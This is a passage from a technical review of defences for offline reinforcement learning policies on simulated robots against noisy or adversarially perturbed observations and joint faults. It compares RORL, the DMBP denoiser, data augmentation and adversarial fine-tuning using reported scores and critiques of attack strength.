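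RORL still loses a great deal to the strongest attack. Yang and colleagues also calculated a mean that gives larger budgets more weight. By that measure, RORL scores 26.7 on Walker2d under the Critic Attack with gradient search, and EDAC scores 18.8. Those attacks use each policy's own critic. RORL's lead on Walker2d was larger when both policies faced the same critic, so its advantage there does not come from misleading the attacker.

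The clean and attack results come from different sets of policies. On Walker2d, training with larger budgets seems to lower the clean score. RORL's policies trained this way score 94.1 under random noise in both the plain and the weighted means, which suggests that this noise hardly affects them and that their clean score is also close to 94. The policies trained with small budgets reached 102.4 on the same dataset.

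Yang and colleagues also attacked the policies from the clean tests, on six datasets with $\epsilon$ up to 0.05. On most of these datasets, RORL's score fell more slowly than EDAC's or SAC-10's. This is the better evidence that one policy can have both a high clean score and some robustness, though only for much smaller perturbations.

Offline robust training looked less effective in a later benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested online and offline methods under many kinds of change. Chen and colleagues selected RORL as their strongest offline robust method. Most robust offline methods scored close to the algorithms they were built on, while online ones often gained more. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets cover too few of the tested changes and that conservative updates may limit the gains.

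They also combined several changes, and RORL fell to less than half of its normal score. On Hopper, they altered friction, mass and motor strength, and added pushes, torque noise and delayed actions. None of these changes falsifies an observation, so the result shows that RORL's protection is narrow but doesn't contradict its results under observation attacks.

### Which parts of RORL matter

Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time on the Walker2d medium dataset and repeated the attacks. In the row marked "OOD loss at logged states only", the penalty still lowers the value of the policy's actions at logged states, but no longer at perturbed ones.

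| Version | Random | Actor, 50 samples | Actor, gradient | Critic, 50 samples | Critic, gradient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| No critic smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| OOD loss at logged states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
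| No OOD loss | 68.4 | 62.0 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

Removing the OOD loss lowers the average score the most, by 26 points. Removing policy smoothing lowers it by 6 points, and removing critic smoothing lowers it by 2.5.

Most of those 26 points are probably lost before any attack begins. Removing the OOD loss lowers the score by 25.7 points even under random noise, which hardly affects the full version. SAC-10 has the same weakness on this dataset, with a clean mean of 46.7 and a standard deviation of 45.3, so some of its seeds evidently failed. The OOD loss seems to prevent such failures, which is a different benefit from resisting false observations.

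Dividing each version's score under attack by its score under random noise gives a rough measure of robustness that depends less on failed seeds. A failed policy scores close to zero with or without an attack, so the ratio mainly reflects the policies that work. Under the Actor Attack with the gradient search, full RORL keeps 60% of its random-noise score, the version without the OOD loss keeps 55%, and the version without policy smoothing keeps 52%. Under the Critic Attack with the same search, the figures are 46%, 32% and 42%. Policy smoothing therefore matters at least as much as the OOD loss against the Actor Attack, which seeks any large change of action, while the OOD loss matters more against the Critic Attack, which seeks a harmful change.

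Critic smoothing helps only under the Critic Attack. The KAIST Critic Defence showed the same pattern on average. In both cases, smoothing may just make the critic less useful to the attacker.

The small weight on the smoothing loss, as well as the ensemble of ten critics, may explain why critic smoothing has so little effect. At $\beta_Q=0.0001$ and $\tau=0.2$, an overestimate at a perturbed state has to reach about 112 before it adds as much to the loss as an error of 1 at a logged state. That is about a quarter of an expert's discounted return on Walker2d, which is about 460. The ablation therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect at a higher weight.

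### Evidence that smoothing causes overestimation

In the clean tests on the same Walker2d dataset, Yang and colleagues varied $\tau$, which controls the asymmetry of the smoothing loss. RORL did worse with symmetric smoothing ($\tau=0.5$) than with no critic smoothing, and also did worse with $\tau=1$, which penalises only underestimates at perturbed states. This fits the idea that raising low estimates is harmful. At the other extreme, $\tau=0$ also did poorly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values at logged states, since the critic can shrink a positive gap by raising its estimate for the clean state instead of lowering the perturbed one.

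Restricting the OOD loss to logged states lowered both clean performance and scores under attack. Yang and colleagues also found that extending the loss to perturbed states lowered the critic's value estimates. They interpret this as correcting the overestimation that smoothing causes, but lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. A direct test would place the simulated robot in perturbed states, measure its returns, and compare them with the estimates of critics trained with and without smoothing. This test can use the simulator even though the learning algorithm must not.

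### Whether smoothing alone gives robustness

HalfCheetah is the clearest test of smoothing alone, because RORL has no OOD loss there and is just SAC-10 with critic and policy smoothing. SAC-10 also works well on this robot on its own. Smoothing raised the average score under attack from 41.1 to 43.6. Scores rose by 2.5 to 3.9 points under the calculated attacks and fell by 1.5 under random noise. With four seeds and no published spread for these scores, it's hard to say how reliable such small differences are.

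On Walker2d, RORL without the OOD loss, which is again SAC-10 with smoothing, averages 45.2, against 31.2 for plain SAC-10. The gain is 20 points under random noise but only 3.5 under the Critic Attack with the gradient search. Smoothing apparently produced more working policies on this dataset without making them much more resistant to the strongest attack. EDAC, which has no smoothing, averages 59.7.

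The weak or negative effects of smoothing on IQL and EDAC fit these results. Only CQL, whose conservative term already lowers the value of unfamiliar actions at logged states, improved substantially. A smoothness penalty may therefore need a critic that is already reasonably reliable. But EDAC's critics are pessimistic too, and smoothing made EDAC less robust overall. The kind of pessimism and the strength of the penalty probably both matter, and Yang and colleagues used nearly the same smoothing settings for EDAC as for RORL instead of retuning them.

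The adversarial part of the training may also be less important than the name suggests, because random perturbations combined with the OOD loss already give much of the benefit. On Walker2d, RORL beat SAC-10 by a wide margin even when it drew just one random perturbed state per logged state, so there was no worst case to choose. More samples improved robustness further, and training on the worst of them did better under large attacks than averaging over them.

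### Cost

Yang and colleagues measured training time on one V100 graphics processor, using Hopper's medium dataset. An epoch is 1,000 training steps, and a full run lasts 3,000 epochs. The last column shows how long a full run would take at the measured speed.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Memory (GB) | Hours for 3,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-10 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| EDAC | 17.9 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
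| RORL | 29.6 | 2.1 | 24.6 |
| CQL | 32.4 | 1.4 | 27.0 |
| PBRL | 103.0 | 1.8 | 85.8 |

RORL takes 2.3 times as long to train as the plain ensemble. It is much faster than PBRL despite the added smoothing, but part of that advantage comes from its code, which runs the ten critics in parallel. The version with a gradient search takes 72.7 seconds per epoch, or about 61 hours for a full run, with no clear gain in robustness.

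Critic smoothing is the slowest of the three additions, since every perturbed state must pass through all ten critics. It also helps least under attack, so Yang and colleagues advise users with limited compute to drop it first. Users who care mainly about performance without attacks might still keep it, because it made training on Walker2d more stable.

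## Defences without adversarial training: denoising observations and augmenting data

RORL and the KAIST defences both perturb observations during training and add a smoothness penalty on the policy's response. Two other approaches omit this penalty. A denoiser estimates the true state from a corrupted observation and passes the estimate to an unchanged policy, while data augmentation adds artificial transitions to the training dataset. If either worked as well as the penalty, the penalty would be unnecessary. The denoiser DMBP recovered much of the score that policies lose to random noise. It also did well under attack, but the attacks were weak. Augmentation raised scores under attack by a few points but did not recover most of the score lost.

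### Estimating the true state

The diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) of Zhihe Yang and Xu (2024) cleans noisy observations before they reach the policy. (Rui Yang, who led the work on RORL, is a different researcher.) DMBP uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. Diffusion models are best known for generating images from pure noise, but DMBP starts from the noisy observation.

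Yang and Xu argue that smoothing can make a policy too cautious and that its protection may fade quickly as the noise grows. Smoothing weakens a policy's reaction to both real and false changes, whereas a policy with a good estimate of the true state can keep reacting at full strength. Their claim that agents cannot be adversarially trained offline is true of training on attacked episodes, which needs a simulator, but not of RORL and the KAIST defences, which attack logged states without one.

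The network has four inputs: the noisy observation, the action the policy has just taken, the estimates of the last four states, and a number $i$ indicating how noisy the observation is. The action is useful because it is known exactly and, together with the previous state, largely determines where the robot should be now. An observation that does not match this prediction is probably wrong.

For training, the program takes a true state $s_t$ from the log and adds Gaussian noise $\xi_t$:

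$$s_t^{(i)}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,s_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\xi_t,\qquad i=1,\dots,10.$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_i$ falls as $i$ rises, so later steps are noisier. With the published settings, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at step 1 and about 0.165 at step 10. This range covers every noise level in the main tests, which go up to 0.15. The network $g_\theta$ learns to predict $\xi_t$, and subtracting a suitable fraction of the prediction moves the state one step closer to its clean value.

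In use, DMBP scales the observation slightly, then denoises it from the step that matches its noise level down to step zero. Every step except the last adds a little new noise, so the result is random. Yang and Xu therefore run 50 copies in parallel and average the results, which keeps the estimate within the range of plausible states.

Without DMBP, a policy like TD3+BC's needs one pass through a small network per decision. DMBP adds up to ten sequential passes, each on 50 copies. A physical robot acting every 8 milliseconds, as the simulated Hopper does, would need each pass to take well under a millisecond. Smoothness penalties add no such delay. However, Yang and Xu need only one denoiser for all the policies they test on a dataset and never retrain a policy.

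### Keeping errors from building up

The denoiser's history consists of its own earlier estimates, so an error in one estimate can carry over to the next. Ordinary diffusion training makes this worse because it supplies the true history from the log, so the network is never trained on histories that contain its own errors.

A one-number example shows the problem. Suppose the estimate gives weight $w$ to a prediction from the previous estimate and weight $1-w$ to the new observation. If the robot's dynamics multiply any deviation by $g$ at each step, the error follows

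$$e_t=w\,g\,e_{t-1}+(1-w)\,n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the error in the observation. During training with a perfect history, a prediction from that history is almost exact, so the network has reason to choose a $w$ near 1. With $w=0.95$ and $g=1.1$, old errors grow by 4.5% per step and are nine times as large after 50 steps. With $w=0.8$ they shrink by 12% per step and soon disappear.

Yang and Xu counter this by training on short stretches of trajectory in which the network must use its own output:

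$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|g_\theta(s_t^{(i)},a_{t-1},h_{t-1},i)-\xi_t\big\|^2+\sum_{m=t+1}^{t+M-1}\big\|g_\theta(s_m^{(i)},a_{m-1},\hat h_{m-1},i)-\xi_m\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is the usual diffusion loss, with the true history $h_{t-1}$. In the remaining terms, the history $\hat h$ contains the network's own estimates for every state from $t$ onwards:

$$\hat s_j=\frac{s_j^{(i)}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;g_\theta(s_j^{(i)},a_{j-1},\hat h_{j-1},i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}.$$

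This formula removes all the predicted noise in one step. It is cruder than the step-by-step procedure DMBP uses when deployed, but fast enough to repeat inside the training loop. The stretch length $M$ is 2 for HalfCheetah, 4 for Walker2d and 6 for Hopper.

Yang and Xu tested the extra terms on Hopper's expert data, where errors accumulate most easily. They used five seeds and a policy from Diffusion QL, an offline algorithm whose actor is itself a diffusion model. With $M=1$, which leaves only the usual loss, errors accumulated severely and got worse as training went on. Larger values of $M$ gave much better scores, especially under strong noise, but increasing $M$ beyond 6 made little further difference.

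The derivation assumes that the first state of each episode is known exactly. This is a strong assumption for simulated robots because their movements are deterministic, so a perfect model could calculate every later state from the true first state and the list of actions, without any sensor readings. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance on true initial states in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*. They also object that the user has to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise. In the published schedule, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to step 4 and noise of 0.10 to step 7, so choosing the right setting requires knowing how noisy the sensors are.

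DMBP also learns only from the log. *ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP assumes the log is clean and offers no protection if someone has corrupted the training data.

### Missing coordinates

A broken sensor may return nothing. Filling in zero for the missing reading can move the observation much further than any perturbation budget used when training with a smoothness penalty, so these penalties offer no particular protection against this failure.

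DMBP handles this case with a method that diffusion models use to fill in missing parts of images. It starts from pure noise and runs 100 denoising steps instead of 10. At each step, it takes the working coordinates from the actual observation, with noise added to match the current step, and the missing ones from the network's denoised output. The two parts may not fit together at first, so DMBP adds one step of noise to the combined state, denoises it again, and repeats this several times before moving on. More repetitions can give a more accurate state but take longer.

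The first observation was complete here too, which gave the denoiser a good starting point. From the second time step onwards, one to five coordinates were missing, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two robots. Yang and Xu removed each coordinate in turn for ten episodes. When more than one was missing, they drew 30 random groups and ran ten episodes with each. On medium-replay data, CQL and RORL with the denoiser lost little compared with complete observations. Because the groups were random, the results describe accidental sensor failure better than an attacker who picks the most harmful coordinates to block.

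### Scores with and without the denoiser

The main tests used five offline algorithms on the expert and medium-replay datasets of the three usual robots. Each score is an average over 100 episodes, 20 from each of five training checkpoints. The table below gives averages over the six combinations of robot and dataset, with noise levels of 0.05 to 0.15 depending on the combination. Each cell gives the score without the denoiser and then with it, except in the column for accurate observations. The noise level is the standard deviation of the "Gaussian" noise and the bound on the "uniform" noise.

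| Policy | Accurate observations | Gaussian | Uniform | Actor Attack | Critic Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 78.0 | 27.4 / 65.0 | 37.2 / 68.4 | 19.4 / 47.8 | 29.6 / 50.9 |
| CQL | 89.1 | 48.1 / 74.9 | 61.6 / 82.0 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 57.1 / 72.3 |
| TD3+BC | 87.7 | 28.6 / 76.6 | 45.6 / 79.0 | 15.6 / 61.1 | 37.6 / 81.9 |
| Diffusion QL | 90.7 | 35.3 / 82.0 | 51.4 / 84.1 | 19.5 / 54.5 | 51.9 / 67.0 |
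| RORL | 97.0 | 64.4 / 78.7 | 69.2 / 83.2 | 44.8 / 74.6 | 65.9 / 79.3 |

The denoiser raises every average score. In the 90 individual comparisons under uniform noise and the two attacks, it lowers the score only six times, and four of those involve RORL. The worst case is RORL on the Hopper expert data, where the score drops from 79.8 to 59.4 under the Critic Attack.

These tables contain no score for a policy that uses the denoiser on accurate observations. A user who leaves the denoiser on all the time would want that score, because even a small estimation error could destabilise a delicate gait.

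The benefit of denoising depends heavily on the dataset. On HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise of 0.10, denoised policies keep 93% to 98% of their normal score when trained on medium-replay data, but only 28% to 50% when trained on expert data. Hopper shows a similar difference, but Walker2d does not. Once noise has pushed the robot out of the narrow range of states in the expert data, both the policy and the denoiser have to extrapolate, so using a separate denoising network doesn't remove the need for varied data. A fast expert gait may also tolerate less error in the denoiser's state estimate.

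Yang and Xu perturb the raw observations, so their noise levels can't be compared with those in the KAIST and RORL studies. An error of 0.1 in a joint angle is nearly 6 degrees, but the same error is slight in a joint velocity of several radians per second. This may be why random noise harms TD3+BC much more here than in the KAIST tests.

### Smoothing against denoising

Without the denoiser, RORL resists every kind of perturbation better than the other four policies. But under Gaussian noise and the Actor Attack, each of the other four does better with the denoiser than RORL does without it, except that BCQ only about matches RORL under Gaussian noise. TD3+BC, the simplest of the four, has no smoothing, but with the denoiser it scores 61.1 under the Actor Attack, compared with 44.8 for RORL without it.

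The comparison is probably unfair to RORL. Yang and Xu trained it with the recommended settings. For expert and medium-replay data, these are the settings used in RORL's clean tests, with budgets of at most 0.01. They then tested it with perturbations of up to 0.15, measured on a different scale. A version trained with larger budgets might have kept more of its score under noise, but with a somewhat lower clean score.

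Even so, RORL without the denoiser did better than TD3+BC with it on Walker2d's medium-replay data. RORL scored 88.7 on clean observations, 89.4 under Gaussian noise of 0.15 and 81.9 under the Actor Attack. TD3+BC with the denoiser scored 77.9 under the same noise and 70.8 under the same attack. On HalfCheetah's expert data, TD3+BC with the denoiser did better, scoring 77.1 at a noise level of only 0.05, while RORL fell from 108.5 to 15.4.

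The two defences also combine reasonably well. Adding the denoiser to RORL raised its average score under the Actor Attack from 44.8 to 74.6. However, CQL with the denoiser reached 74.4, so adding smoothing to the denoiser made almost no difference on average. With the denoiser, RORL scored higher than CQL on all three medium-replay datasets but lower on all three expert datasets.

### How hard the attacks tried

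A denoiser can look robust simply because the attacker looks for observations that would fool the policy without it. Yang and Xu instead attack the policy and denoiser together. Their attacker draws 20 random observations within the budget, runs each through DMBP, and keeps the one whose denoised state does the most harm, as measured by the Actor or Critic Attack.

The search is weak because it uses no gradients and makes only 20 random draws, fewer than the 50 in the RORL study's sampling search. All the candidates are random noise, which is what DMBP learned to remove, and an observation built from gradients could look quite different. A gradient search did much more damage to EDAC than random sampling did, but DMBP has not been tested against a gradient search.

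Judging by the scores, the Critic Attack in particular appears to have been too weak. It does less damage than plain Gaussian noise to all five undefended policies. This is partly because Gaussian noise often exceeds the budget, but Diffusion QL also scores about the same under the attack as under uniform noise, and TD3+BC with the denoiser scores slightly higher under the attack than under uniform noise.

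The attack also doesn't exploit the denoiser's memory, because it picks the most harmful observation for the current step without accounting for how the resulting estimate will affect later steps. In the one-number example with $w=0.9$ and $g=1$, independent random errors mostly cancel, and the estimate's error settles at about 23% of the noise in the observations. But if an attacker adds the same offset at every step, the estimate drifts towards it, covering 88% of the distance in 20 steps and nearly all of it eventually. Each false observation has only a tenth of its full effect at first, so repeating the offset offers little benefit to a search that looks only one step ahead.

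Real DMBP is nonlinear and may resist such drift better than the example does. But it trains on errors that are independent from one step to the next, and its loss has no term for errors that all point the same way. Slowly drifting sensors could cause the same problem without an attacker. Ada and colleagues argue that real environments often have abrupt offsets that change over time, and that tests with synthetic noise miss these.

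A stronger test would be an attack that uses gradients through the denoising steps and over several time steps at once. This is possible because every step is differentiable and the attacker can average over the random draws. A simpler test would shift every observation in an episode by the same offset, as large as the perturbation budget allows. Until someone runs tests like these, DMBP's results are good evidence of robustness to sensor noise but only weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

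### Adding noise to the training data

Data augmentation takes less computation than denoising once deployed, because the policy stays a single network with no memory. An early offline version is S4RL (Sinha et al., 2021), which in its simplest form adds Gaussian noise to the logged states during training. S4RL also has an adversarial variant, but *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) includes only the Gaussian one in its comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

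Noise of this kind acts as a mild smoothness penalty, as the earlier linear model shows. If the correct output is $2x$ and the model $kx$ has to produce it from a noisy input $x+n$, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(k(x+n)-2x)^2\big]=(k-2)^2+\sigma^2k^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\quad k=\frac{2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Random noise with $\sigma=0.1$ reduces the slope by 1%. With 17 independent inputs, it still reduces each slope by 1%, because random errors partly cancel, whereas an adversarial penalty with $\epsilon=0.1$ and a weight of 1 would reduce each slope by about 15%. Random noise is therefore a much weaker regulariser at the same nominal size.

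### Mixing neighbouring transitions

Another option, called Mixup, is to blend two logged transitions into a new one. It works well on images, but Gao and colleagues argue that it fails on physical states because the dynamics are not linear. If a walking robot stands on its left leg in one state and its right leg in another, the average of the two may be a posture the robot never adopts, and the average of the two next states is not the state that would follow from that posture.

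The error from averaging two logged transitions grows quickly with the distance between their starting states. If the next state is the square of the current one, then halfway between states 0 and 2 the true next state is 1, but averaging the two logged next states gives 2. Halfway between 0 and 0.2, which are ten times closer together, the true value is 0.01 and the average is 0.02, so the error is a hundred times smaller. Gao and colleagues prove a looser result, that the error in the learned transitions is at most the difference between the real and synthetic outcomes plus a constant times the distance between the real and synthetic inputs.

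Their method, boundary-aware data augmentation, mixes each transition only with a close neighbour. It measures the distance between two states as the largest difference in any coordinate. The temporal version looks at the states just before and just after the present one and takes the closer. The spatial version searches the whole dataset for the nearest state, which may come from a different episode. With $x_n$ for the neighbour's values, the method then computes

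$$b=\min\big(\|s-s_n\|_\infty,\ \beta\big),\qquad \alpha\sim U(0,b),\qquad x^\star=x+\alpha\,(x_n-x),$$

where $x$ stands in turn for the state, action, reward and next state. The limit $\beta$ starts at 0.2 and declines during training. Half of each training batch comes from the original data and half from the synthetic.

Gao and colleagues checked the synthetic transitions on Walker2d's medium data by putting the mixed states and actions into the simulator and comparing the outcomes. The spatial version was the most accurate, followed by the temporal version and then Mixup. Scores followed the same order with only a tenth of the data. ANQ, a recent offline algorithm with four critics, scored a total of 530 over twelve datasets. Mixup lowered this to 383 and Gaussian state noise left it almost unchanged at 525, while the temporal and spatial versions raised it to 620 and 621. The benefit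 nearly disappeared on full datasets, where IQL's total rose by less than 2%.

This result concerns learning from little data, and I would expect a smaller benefit for robustness. One reason is that the method doesn't train the policy to ignore false observations. It changes the target action along with the state, so in the linear model every synthetic example still has the correct output $2x^\star$ and the slope stays at 2. The augmentation can remove errors between neighbouring data points, but it preserves all the sensitivity needed to fit the data.

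The other reason is that the synthetic states lie very close to the originals. The formula moves a state a fraction of the way towards its neighbour, and limits that fraction to the distance between them. A neighbour 0.05 away therefore allows a shift of at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. To shift a state by 0.025, the budget in the attack tests, the neighbour would have to be at least 0.158 away. Even then, the state would move only towards that neighbour, whereas an attacker can move it in any direction.

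### IQL under attack

Gao and colleagues first added Gaussian noise to the observations of policies trained on HalfCheetah's full medium-expert data. At a standard deviation of 0.05, TD3+BC's score fell from 90.8 to 42.2. When trained with S4RL's noise, it scored 43.5, compared with 42.9 for temporal augmentation and 44.6 for spatial augmentation. Every method lost about half of its normal score, and the differences between them were small.

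They then attacked IQL on the same dataset, with a budget of 0.025 per coordinate. For the black-box attacks, they computed perturbations on a separate IQL policy trained on HalfCheetah's medium data, then applied them to the victim. Iterated FGSM repeats FGSM's single gradient step. When not attacked, IQL scored 86.8 without augmentation and 88.3 with either augmentation.

| Attack | Steps | IQL | Temporal | Spatial |
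|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 15 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| White-box PGD | 30 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| White-box iterated FGSM | 15 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| White-box iterated FGSM | 30 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Black-box PGD | 15 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 55.1 |
| Black-box PGD | 30 | 47.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Black-box iterated FGSM | 15 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Black-box iterated FGSM | 30 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

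Under the 15-step white-box PGD attack, the gains are 0.7 and 1.2 points (1.4% and 2.4%). With five seeds and standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.0, each mean has a standard error of about 1 point, so these gains could easily be chance. Spatial augmentation doubles the score under the white-box iterated FGSM attack from 6.2 to 12.4, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the policy still loses 86% of its normal score.

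The results also raise doubts about the attacks. PGD and iterated FGSM are nearly the same procedure, except that PGD usually starts from a random point. Given the same budget and number of steps, they should do similar damage, but PGD leaves IQL with 50 points and iterated FGSM leaves it with 6. Either the PGD attack was badly tuned or the iterated FGSM attack exceeded the stated budget, for example by omitting the projection.

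White-box single-step FGSM leaves IQL with a score of 68.3, but adding a random start lowers this to 45.1. This large drop suggests that the gradient at the clean observation gave a poor attack direction, as it does for the Actor Attack. With a random start, perturbations computed on the other policy do more damage than those computed on IQL itself, lowering the score to 39.5. A well-designed white-box attack should be at least as strong as a black-box one, so the white-box scores probably overstate how much return these policies would keep under a stronger attack.

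Augmentation does not lower the clean score on this dataset and adds no computation when the policy runs. It compares well here with the KAIST Actor Defence, which lowered the clean score without helping under attack. For a policy trained on plentiful data, however, neither Gaussian noise nor neighbour mixing has come close to restoring the score lost under attack.

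## Adversarial fine-tuning after offline training

Every offline defence so far trains the policy only on the log, so the policy never experiences the consequences of mistakes caused by an attack. In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, the policy first learns from the log and then continues learning in the environment, a stage known as fine-tuning. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, use this second stage to train simulated legged robots with faulty joints. Their method greatly raised scores under damaging faults, but on Hopper the clean score fell by a quarter.

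The faults are action perturbations. The policy receives the robot's true state, but the joints do not produce the torque it outputs. Only part of the argument applies to false observations.

### What the log leaves out

If a fault changes the policy's action $a$ in state $s$ to $\tilde a=(1+\delta)\odot a$, the reward and next state depend on $\tilde a$, but the log records what followed $a$. A penalty on the networks' outputs cannot supply the missing reward and next state. The same group's earlier attempt to alter the logged actions failed because the log lacked these outcomes.

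The second part of the argument is that conservatism can keep an offline policy from compensating for a fault. If a joint delivers 70% of its commanded torque, the policy has to command 0.86 to get 0.6, but offline methods discourage commands that differ much from the logged ones. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto state as a lemma that if good performance under a fault needs commands outside the permitted distance from the logged behaviour, a method that enforces that limit cannot be expected to learn them from the log. The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions. They also concede that offline training may be enough when the log already contains the necessary actions.

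Commanding more torque only partly compensates for the weak joint. Commands are capped at 1, so the joint never delivers more than 0.7. The policy also observes only the current state, not $\delta$ directly, so in a given state it issues the same command whether or not the joint is faulty. It therefore can't restore the original gait in both cases and needs one that tolerates either. Practice seems more likely to produce such a gait than a log of healthy walking.

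A policy can sometimes be made robust to action perturbations without new interaction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) describes RFQI, which optimises for the worst of a set of possible environments but trains on data from a single unperturbed one. In one test with a 40% chance of action perturbation, it earned 75% more reward than the same kind of algorithm without the robust objective. Logged data can evidently be used to train a policy to choose cautiously among the actions the data covers.

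### Training with faulty joints

The method first trains a policy with TD3+BC for 5 million steps on the D4RL expert dataset for Hopper, HalfCheetah or Ant. It then uses differential evolution to search for the constant joint faults that most reduce this policy's performance, within the same budgets as in the group's 2024 comparison of offline and online policies. Finally, it fine-tunes the actor and critic with ordinary TD3 for 1 million steps in the simulator, with faults drawn from the stored set.

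During fine-tuning, the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves towards

$$y=r(s,\tilde a)+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\phi'_i}\big(s',\pi_{\theta'}(s')+\xi\big),\qquad s'\sim P(\cdot|s,\tilde a),$$

where $\xi$ is TD3's small smoothing noise. The estimate is for the commanded action $a$, but the reward and next state come from the executed action $\tilde a$. Storing $\tilde a$ instead would give a correct record of a healthy robot, and the critic would learn nothing about faults.

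The formal objective is to maximise return under the worst fault, but the algorithm optimises a milder one, the average return over healthy and faulty data. If a command is worth 100 on a healthy robot and 20 on a faulty one, a critic trained with faults in a tenth of its data learns a value of 92, and one trained with faults in half of its data learns 60. The stored faults also stay the same while the policy changes.

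The probability of a fault, $q$, is 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two. In the text, $q$ applies per episode, but in the pseudocode it applies at each time step. With $q=0.1$, the first version gives a faulty joint in about one episode out of ten, while the second makes a joint malfunction briefly throughout every episode. The fault is always present in the tests.

Fine-tuning omits TD3+BC's imitation term. Keeping the term slowed learning and slightly lowered the final scores. This fits the argument about conservatism only loosely, because by then the term pulls the actor mostly towards its own recent commands. On Hopper it does so entirely, since no offline data goes into the buffer there. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports a related conflict in experiments with CQL, where removing the offline data often caused a sharp initial drop and strong conservatism limited later improvement.

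### Scores with a fixed fault probability

The table gives D4RL normalised scores, averaged over five runs with 100 test episodes each. "From scratch" means online training under adversarial faults with no offline stage.

| Robot | Test condition | Offline only | From scratch | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | no fault | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
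| | random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| | adversarial | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | no fault | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| | random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| | adversarial | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | no fault | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| | random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| | adversarial | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

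Fine-tuning with adversarial faults gives the best score under adversarial faults on every robot. It beats fine-tuning with random faults by 26 points on Hopper and 35 on Ant, but by less than 4 points on HalfCheetah. The published standard errors are all below 2 points, but they were calculated as if the 500 episodes were independent. If most of the variation lies between the five runs, the true standard errors could be up to ten times as large.

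The share of the improvement that depends on training with faults varies by robot. Fine-tuning without any faults achieves 67% of the improvement on HalfCheetah and 48% on Ant, but only 4% on Hopper. One possible reason is that ordinary practice teaches some recovery. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022), which introduced this kind of fault search, found that the attacks hardly affected a simulated humanoid. It suggests that the humanoid had learned not to fall by falling often in training. It also suggests that joint torques affect the humanoid's walking less because fewer feet touch the ground.

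Fine-tuning with random faults seems the better choice for a robot whose likely faults are not adversarial. It requires no search, and the resulting policies score highest under random faults on all three robots. They also have higher clean scores than the policies fine-tuned without faults, which contradicts the paper's claim that a policy does best when its fine-tuning condition matches the test.

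The comparison with training from scratch mainly measures learning speed. The from-scratch policy scores only 34.4 on a healthy Ant, whereas the online TD3 agent in the 2024 comparison reached the equivalent of 130 after more than 3 million steps without faults, so longer training might have closed much of the gap.

The offline baseline is also weak, because expert data produced the most fragile policies in that comparison. TD3+BC trained on medium data scored the equivalent of 23 on Hopper, 31 on HalfCheetah and 36 on Ant under faults designed against it. This is about as good as fine-tuning without faults and required no new interaction, but it is far below adversarial fine-tuning.

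### Faults designed for the old policy

The test faults come from new searches, but according to an appendix, those searches target the pretrained policy. The faults are therefore tailored to the offline policy and not to the fine-tuned policies. Repeated searches against one policy may also return similar faults. In the Ant experiment of Otomo and colleagues, most of the final candidates concentrated on the hip and ankle of a single leg. A fine-tuned policy may therefore have trained on nearly the same faults used to test it, and a search against that policy itself could expose new weaknesses.

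Results under a second kind of attack suggest that this concern is real. This attack uses PGD at every time step to choose a new joint perturbation with a low critic value, and it again targets the pretrained policy. On Ant, the pretrained policy scores 72.1 under this attack, but 3 million steps of fine-tuning with constant faults make it more vulnerable, lowering the score to 49.6. Policies fine-tuned with the step-by-step attack score 97.1. Under constant faults, however, they score 103.1, compared with 118.5 for policies fine-tuned with constant faults. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, both kinds of fine-tuning improve on the pretrained policy under both attacks.

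The step-by-step attack is far from optimal. An attacker who can change the fault at every step could also repeat the best constant fault, so an optimal step-by-step attack would do at least as much damage. But PGD leaves the pretrained Ant at 72.1, while the constant fault takes it to −21.0. Like the Critic Attack on observations, PGD relies on an imperfect critic and looks only one action ahead.

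### Scheduling the faults

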